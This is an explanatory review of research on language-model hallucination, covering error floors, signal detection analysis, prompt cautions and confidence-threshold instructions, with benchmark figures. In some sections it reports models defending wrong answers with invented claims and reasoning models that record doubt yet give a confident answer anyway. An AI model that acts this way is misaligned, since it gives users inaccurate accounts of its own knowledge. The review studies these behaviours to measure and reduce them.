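For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The errors come from birthdays the model has never seen, since it could memorise those it saw once. The share seen once is used to estimate how common unseen birthdays are. If a fifth of the birthdays encountered so far came up only once, roughly a fifth of those encountered next will be new. Models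 rarely get capital cities wrong because almost every capital appears many times in the training text.

The full version, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that contain a fact seen only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18% minus δ. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the floor is close to the best possible. A model that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses at random on the rest and abstains as often as people do in the training text has an error rate very near s.

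Hallucination is not inevitable, because the floor disappears if a model is free to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. If it says "I don't know" for every birthday it has never seen, it abstains on questions that the training text answers, so δ rises to about 0.2. This cancels s, and the theorem no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues make the same point in the 2025 preprint with a system that never hallucinates but answers few questions, because it uses only a fixed database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

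Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the theorem already allows for them. They teach a model how often people abstain on a question, which has little to do with whether the model itself has the answer. The model has to depart from the patterns in its training text and abstain when it lacks the answer. Such a model can have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the usual sense, for example by being right about 75% of the time when it is 75% confident.

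Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests score models by the share of questions they get right, so a model can gain points by guessing but not by abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always help either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

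### Moving the cut-off

An instruction could reduce hallucination by improving the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or by making the model less likely to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these two effects.

Suppose that a model would answer 600 of 1,000 questions rightly and 400 wrongly. Each answer comes with an internal confidence score. The scores of the right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1), and those of the wrong answers follow N(0,1). The model answers only when its score exceeds a cut-off k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

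right answers = 600 × Φ(1 − k) and wrong answers = 400 × Φ(−k)

| Cut-off (k) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong share of all answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 0 | 505 | 200 | 28% |
| 1 | 300 | 63 | 17% |
| 2 | 95 | 9 | 9% |

Raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 prevents 137 wrong answers and loses 205 right ones. It doesn't change the model's knowledge or how much the two distributions overlap. The lost right answers are probably the side effect Goldberg was looking for. If the signal were better, so that the right answers followed N(2,1), a cut-off of 1 would give 505 right answers and still 63 wrong ones.

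A fall in the number of wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when it is hallucinating. A model with no signal could halve its errors by skipping half the questions at random. But 40% of the answers it gave would still be wrong, so this percentage is more informative than the number of errors. To show that an instruction improved the signal, a test would have to find more right answers for the same number of wrong ones.

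Researchers measure the two effects separately as

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of Φ. In this example, H is the share of the 600 questions that the model answers and F is the share of the 400. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates the two groups, while the criterion, c, measures how reluctant it is to answer. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 raises c from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves d′ at 1.

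Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gives a real example. They also amplified the parts of each model that favour abstaining and, separately, the parts that favour answering. The published averages allow a rough calculation of d′:

| Condition | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 68% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Abstaining parts amplified | 59% | 20% | 1.1 |
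| Answering parts amplified | 79% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Separate classifier | 87% | about 25% | 1.8 |

Amplifying either set of parts mostly moved the cut-off, whereas the classifier made better use of the information inside the models.

Instructions also seem to act mainly on the cut-off, at least for safety. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 were more inclined to refuse when told to refuse harmful requests than when told to answer directly. The effect on d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, was smaller and varied between models. Prompts to answer only when the evidence supports it, the closest to "do not hallucinate", gave a d′ of 2.25, compared with 2.46 for prompts to answer directly. Clearer wording made the models more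 inclined to refuse without reliably improving their judgement. The evidence for the three commercial models is limited, because each saw only 28 to 30 requests. Spotting a dangerous request is also a different skill from spotting one's own false statement.

A single accuracy score can hide this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that score 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely uses the tool, while the other uses it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't. Adjusting models' internal activity could make them more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

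A newer model can also be better than its predecessor at telling when to hold back, or it can just be more or less willing to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at distinguishing cases where it should act from cases where it should not (a d′ of 1.78 compared with 1.37). DeepSeek's newer model had nearly the same d′ as its predecessor and was mainly more willing to act.

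The worked example simplifies by giving the two distributions the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials on factual questions with three models and found clearly different spreads, so the exact trade-off between right and wrong answers will differ from the table's. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, altered both sensitivity and criterion, so it isn't safe to assume that a given change affects only one of them.

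### Improving the signal

An instruction can do more than move the cut-off if it leads the model to obtain new information. The model can do this by reasoning before it answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so it can't read the letters directly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

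Spelling out a word helps a model count its letters, but reasoning cannot produce a birthday that was not in the model's training data. Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to abstain from answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which such training worsened abstention by 24% on average, although this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

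A model can also check an answer after writing it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Interpreting these rates also requires knowing how often the models reject correct claims, because a model that rejected every claim would catch every mistake.

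Kalai and colleagues tested a check that allows such a comparison. The model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Judging by their published scores for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, while right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. That is a much better trade-off than in the worked example, where raising the cut-off lost more right answers than wrong ones. The second answer adds information because a guess tends to change between attempts, while a stored fact tends not to.

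This check would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays. It would sometimes have missed the miscounted Ds, because two attempts could give the same wrong number. It would probably also miss many of the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found, which recurred across different prompts more often than other errors did.

Retrieval, searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, can supply facts that the model never learned. But some facts are in no document, and irrelevant material can make a model answer more often without giving it the facts it needs. In one of Aggarwal's experiments, models answered 24.5% of the unpredictable questions without a market panel, 37.6% with a real one and 36.8% with one whose numbers were all invented.

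## What happens when a model is told not to make things up

Researchers can test whether a caution helps by asking a model the same questions with and without it and counting the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Few experiments report all three, and none of the main ones used the exact words "do not hallucinate". They tested related but more specific wording, such as a warning that the prompt may be misleading or permission to say "I don't know".

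### Warnings that the prompt may be wrong

Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with false premises in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*. They had three open models with 13 billion parameters complete 150 sentences such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because". A good answer points out that Saturn is the second largest. The standard instruction asked for a completion with "factually correct information", which is close to a positive version of "do not hallucinate". Even so, LLaMA-2 corrected the premise only 47% of the time, Orca-2 40% and Vicuna 22%. In the other cases, the models accepted the premise and usually invented a reason for it.

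The researchers then added "Note that the prompt can be misleading as well" to LLaMA-2's instruction. This somewhat improved its answers to false premises, and adding worked examples to the prompt improved them further. But the warning made its answers to true premises worse, though it had completed nearly all of them correctly before. Given the true statement that ice is less dense than water, the warned model treated the prompt as possibly mistaken and answered that ice is denser.

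Abstention hardly matters in this test, because every prompt has a correct response. The warning seems to have made LLaMA-2 more likely to contradict any prompt, whether true or false. When Varshney and colleagues asked it directly whether the prompts were factually correct, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had little ability to tell which ones to contradict. After the warning, it responded to a prompt claiming that golf balls are not smaller than basketballs with a false statement phrased as a correction: "Contrary to popular belief, golf balls are actually larger than basketballs."

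Omar and colleagues reported a larger benefit in *Communications Medicine* (2025). They put one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, into each of 300 fictional patient cases. Six models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their answers on average, and in 44% when the prompt included an instruction designed to prevent this. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. To judge whether the instruction made the models more discerning, we would need to know how often it made them question genuine tests.

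### A ban that should change nothing

Adding a prohibition can lower accuracy for reasons other than caution. In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added "without generating unrelated text" to the instruction "Answer the following question". Nobody wants unrelated text in an answer, so the addition should have made no difference. They tested this wording, and versions that replaced "unrelated" with a synonym, on three models that Google had instruction-tuned with a collection of templates called FLAN.

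Accuracy fell in all three. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the largest model, FLAN-UL2, dropped from 34.5% to about 21%, while the smallest lost about 3 points. The choice of noun also mattered. FLAN-UL2 scored about the same with a ban on unrelated "answers" as with no ban, but a ban on unrelated "questions" cut its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 53% to 18%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably often stopped replying in the expected format, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

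Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the surface patterns of the FLAN templates, which contain only positive instructions. These models are old and small, and current ones probably react less strongly. Still, a test of "do not hallucinate" should include a harmless sentence of similar length as a control. Otherwise, a change in accuracy could come from the presence of extra words rather than their meaning.

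### Permission to abstain

The most favourable results come from tasks in which the model can check the supplied text for an answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, each with a space for supporting text. For 10 questions, the text contained the answer. For the other 40, it was missing, off the point or contradictory, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that nothing supported. Hintsanen then added a system prompt telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

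| Model | Right answers to the 10 answerable questions, without → with the instruction | Answers to the 40 unanswerable questions, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 → 9 | 15 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 → 9 | 19 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 → 9 | 25 → 2 |

GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 50% to 82% of all questions, close to the ideal of 80%. This is a far better trade-off than in the earlier worked example, where the lowest cut-off lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it prevented. The difference makes sense because the models could look for the evidence in the prompt instead of assessing their own knowledge.

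The test had only 10 answerable questions, though, so the instruction's effect on correct answers is uncertain. Even if the instruction made a model lose a quarter of its correct answers, a test this small would show a loss of one or none about 24% of the time.

Hintsanen also tested the models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and left the space for supporting text empty. Without the instruction, no model abstained. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The scoring counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one from memory, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. The result is good evidence that the two newer models followed the instruction better, but it can't show whether they could tell which questions they could answer correctly.

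*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test that covers more kinds of unanswerable question. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false assumption or leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or adding a serious caveat also counts as abstaining. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

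Without any special instruction, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, had an average recall of 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Recall varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

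Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a long system prompt that instructed the model to avoid guessing and respond "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The prompt also told the model to question requests that were nonsensical, underspecified or based on incorrect assumptions, and gave its knowledge cutoff date. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, while precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. The researchers consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

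The prompt's descriptions of faulty questions may help as much as its permission to abstain, since a model told to look for missing details may find more of them. Precision can also hold steady while the model declines more questions that it could have answered. Suppose a model faces 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. At first it abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 6 of the answerable ones, and after a caution it abstains on 80 and 8. Precision is 91% both times, but the model now declines a third more answerable questions.

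### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

The 24% average fall in abstention after training for reasoning, mentioned earlier, comes from this benchmark. The underlying scores show that it is a fall of 24 percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
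| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The two models abstained about a third less often than they did at the start. They also became slightly more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

The reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from the answer. In one case, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the opening of a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall, leaving only the question about its speed and four answer options. In its reasoning, the s1.1 model identified that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the options, and chose 6√2 metres per second. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

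Letting the models reason for longer did not solve this. As s1.1's reasoning grew longer, its accuracy improved, but its recall stayed flat or fell. On science questions with missing context, the recall of OpenAI's o1 was 63% at low effort, 78% at the default and 60% at high effort. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite, confident answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

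### How current models respond to an invitation to admit ignorance

AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the most prominent current benchmark of whether models guess when they don't know a fact, and its prompt already cautions them against guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, medicine and software. Models cannot search for the answers. The prompt tells them to reply with only the answer, but to say so if they don't know it or need more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

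The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get fully right. An answer that says it doesn't know and then mentions possible answers counts as an abstention.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Every model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so these figures also measure how well each one follows that instruction. GPT-6.2 Astra still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it couldn't get right.

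Some of those answers were neither guesses nor disobedience. The instruction applies when the model doesn't know the answer, and a model with a firmly stored false belief has no sign that it doesn't know. The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found would count against a model on this benchmark even if it were trying to comply. The benchmark also has no version without the invitation, so it can't show how much the invitation helps.

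The rate can change quickly between models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had only declined to answer more often, it should have lost some right answers. It may be better at detecting its errors, or it may decline more often but also be able to answer more questions correctly, so that the two effects on accuracy cancelled out. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not directly comparable with the 51%, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October, removing ones that had become too easy and adding new ones. It did not mention any change to the prompt when it announced the revision.

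### Why fewer wrong answers can mislead

A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model's answers are more trustworthy. Users want to know how often the answers a model gives are wrong, which can be roughly calculated from the published scores. The table uses results from before the October revision and leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
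|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |

The first three rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues, and the last uses figures Artificial Analysis published in 2026. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but more than half of its answers are wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.1 has a high hallucination rate, but only about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate covers only the third of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which are presumably the hardest.

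A model can also lower its hallucination rate by skipping questions at random. The model in the earlier example gave 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. If it skipped half of the questions, its rate would fall from 100% to 29% (200 ÷ 700), but its answers would be no more reliable.

One measure in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, avoids this problem by dividing the number of hallucinated responses by the number of questions the model answered. Skipping questions at random would not change this rate. But a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined all the others would get a perfect score, so the rate should be reported with the number of abstentions.

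AA-Omniscience's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the example, random skipping would lower it from 20 to 10, a sensible penalty. But if a model's score is negative, random skipping raises it. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. The model that attempted the fewest questions attempted 42% of them.

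On Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. With only about a billion parameters, it can't store much specialist knowledge, so it probably declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is more impressive because Carbon also had the highest overall score on the benchmark, which it could not have reached by declining most questions. To judge Argon's 4%, we would also need to know its share of right answers.

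### Why a caution might help

The simplest explanation for any benefit is that a warning makes the model stricter about when to answer. If so, some right answers should disappear along with the wrong ones, and no wrong answer should become right. This explanation fits the abstention tests fairly well, but it can't explain every improvement from a prompt. Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, found that a prompt designed to keep models to the supplied information raised accuracy by 12% on average and by up to 28%. Being stricter only removes answers, so the prompt must have changed which answers the models gave.

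A caution could also make a model reason more carefully. If so, most of the benefit should disappear when the model has to answer immediately. Reasoning models often find the problem without any caution, and the ladder example suggests that a system prompt may help them mainly by making it acceptable to act on a doubt they have already written down.

Finally, a caution such as "don't guess" might work by association. People often write it in careful settings, and a model may continue in that style without checking anything. If so, another careful-sounding sentence should help about as much, even if it never mentions truth or guessing. LLaMA-2's reply about golf balls shows the risk that a model can copy the style of careful writing and still be wrong. The experiments with FLAN models also show that added words can change answers regardless of what the words mean, although the effect there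 was harmful.

None of these tests separates the three explanations. A good test would compare the caution with a harmless sentence, with and without reasoning, and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time. It would also compare results at the same level of abstention. If a caution makes a model decline 300 of 1,000 questions, the researcher could take the model's answers without the caution, discard the 300 in which it was least confident, and see whether the remaining 700 contain more right answers than the 700 given with the caution.

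## Instructions to answer only above a stated confidence

Most cautions don't state how sure the model must be before it answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. An instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" sets the cut-off. It is also easier to test, because a researcher can change the number and see whether the model changes which questions it answers.

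### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L

This is better than abstaining when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold t is 75%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points on average. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Without a penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

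Kalai and colleagues obtain the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and an error scores 0. Answering scores p on average, so it beats abstaining when p > t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version's scores of 1, 0 and −L, so the same decisions are best in both versions. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the 80% guess beats abstaining by 0.05 points, which rescales to 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, the same as in the penalty version.

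They use the term "open rubric" for questions whose prompts explain the scoring, and they propose adding these explanations to existing benchmarks. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. They acknowledge that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

Because the model has to use its own estimate of p, an overconfident model can follow the rule and still score badly.

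### Scores below always abstaining

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question without a scoring rule and then with rules for confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The rule for 75% begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gives abstaining 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At a threshold of 0, they told the models never to abstain.

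With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores on the scale where an abstention scores 0. The last two columns come from the paper's extended data, which Moon reprints in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
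|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped all four models at a penalty of 1, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would have scored better by declining every question. They abstained more, but not enough to make their remaining answers reliable. Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a penalty of 9, which means that at most 75% of its answers were right, although the rule required each to have a 90% chance of being right. For the other three models, the maximum was 77% to 80%.

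Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. The models may have applied the threshold correctly to estimates that were too high, but they may also have had better estimates and given the number in the prompt too little weight. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The check described earlier, in which a model abstains if two attempts disagree, improved the scores at every penalty above 0, so the models could have made better decisions with information they could produce themselves.

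### Conflicting evidence on whether the stakes matter

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly responded to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. They introduced a test called RiskEval and ran it on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and an error lost a stated number of points. The penalties ran from 0.1 to 100, corresponding to confidence thresholds from 9% to 99%. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very difficult expert questions).

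The models barely changed how often they abstained when the penalty changed, even on HLE, where they got most questions wrong. The confidence they stated with their answers hardly changed either, which is appropriate because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Some of this apparent indifference is consistent with the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence on HLE averaged 89%, which would often have justified answering at penalties up to about 8. The failures were clearer at penalties of 10 and above, where the models' decisions on HLE matched what the rule required, given their stated confidence, in only 12% to 62% of cases. Even this measure favours overconfident models, because a model that always claimed 100% confidence and always answered would match the rule perfectly.

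Wang and colleagues then told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low. This made almost no difference. Applying the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards, outside the model, worked better and raised all ten models' average scores on HLE at the high penalties. All ten still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too inflated for even a perfectly applied threshold to remove enough errors.

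In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a different design and found that thresholds had a much larger effect. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and Qwen 80B. They told each model to choose an answer and silently rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If the rating was above a threshold T, the model was to output the number of its answer. Otherwise it was to output "5", which meant asking an "oracle" model for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

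Abstention rose with the threshold. To see how closely GPT-4o followed the instruction, the researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it had given the options when it could not abstain. They then fitted a formula for T₅₀, the threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer and abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the result is

T₅₀ ≈ 1.80 × C − 97.6

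where C is confidence in percent. An obedient model would have T₅₀ = C. For GPT-4o, a confidence of 80% gives a T₅₀ of about 46%, so the model often abstained although its confidence was well above the threshold.

The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. An obedient model that is 80% confident would never abstain at a threshold of 0% and always abstain at 90%. At that confidence, GPT-4o's fitted chances of abstaining are about 18% and 80%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. That is a clear error, because a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

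Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes abstention, by changing it directly inside Gemma. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity, or subtracting it, moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. This shows that the difference affects abstention, but it may also reflect a general readiness to answer, because the researchers selected the questions partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining.

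Gemma's accuracy results fit this concern. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59% to 54%. The questions it declined at the strictest setting were therefore not much harder for it than the ones it answered.

The two groups may disagree because their prompts differed. Wang and colleagues gave the models a penalty, left them to work out the threshold, and asked for their "best answer". Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, set out the steps in order and offered help as the alternative to answering. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues, as described by Moon, supports this explanation. Models in that study made better choices when they faced the decision separately, or when the researchers split it into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the stakes. The range of stakes cannot explain the disagreement, because both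 groups went from almost no risk to near certainty. The choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both groups tested members of the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next families.

Kumaran and colleagues' choices also made a positive result more likely. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when allowed to. With their original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that thresholds can affect a model's decisions under a suitable prompt, but not that they usually do.

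### Abstaining without following the threshold

A score or an abstention rate can obscure three separate things: whether the model abstains, whether it follows the threshold, and whether it declines the right questions. A model that declines 90% of questions at every threshold abstains often but does not adjust to the threshold. If a model declines more questions as the threshold rises but chooses them at random, it appears to follow the threshold without declining the right questions.

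Moon designed an experiment to separate the three. It used 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of them is close to the strongest current models. The short factual questions came from two existing collections, TriviaQA and PopQA.

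The prompts came in four versions, with or without Kalai and colleagues' rule and with or without the line 'Reply with only your answer, or with "I abstain".' The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

| | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | No rule, with line | 50%, with line | 75%, with line | 90%, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
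| OLMo 3 7B (released version) | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B (released version) | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

At a threshold of 75%, the additional line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, whereas the rule requires abstention to rise.

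Abstention rates for Mistral and Phi-4 changed by less than 3 points, even though both models had plenty of room to abstain more. A lack of room therefore cannot be the main reason rates stayed nearly flat, although it does limit a model that already abstains on 93% of questions.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold number did. At a fixed threshold of 75%, one paraphrase of the rule produced 10% abstention and another produced 35%. Asking the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55%. When Moon combined the rule with a request to reply in a few words, abstention was 9%, so the additional line probably worked because it specified how to abstain, not because of its request for a short reply.

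The measured abstention rate also depends on how researchers count abstentions. Without the additional line, a program that searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Most of the abstentions recorded for these models are replies that a grading model judged to contain no answer.

Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, because declining at 50% implies that its confidence is no higher than 50%. Across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the 12 checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions. The rate ranged from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3.

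These figures don't measure how often models disobeyed. OLMo 2 made few inconsistent decisions mainly because it answered nearly every question, which is consistent but doesn't follow the instruction. Some reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's estimate. Even so, a model that compared a fixed estimate with the threshold could not produce any reversals.

With the additional line, inconsistent decisions were rarer, occurring on 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. The decisions mostly fit a model that gives itself less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question. The released OLMo 3 acted as if its chance was below 50% on 483 of 500 questions, and when Moon forced it to answer those, it got 32% right. At a threshold of 50%, declining them all was therefore better than answering them all, but a model with better estimates could have picked out many of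 the questions it knew.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon removed this obstacle by putting the estimate in the prompt. For each of 50 questions, the model saw its own earlier answer and a statement that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct. It then had to give the answer or abstain under Kalai and colleagues' rule. A model that follows the rule would give an answer with a 70% chance of being correct at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

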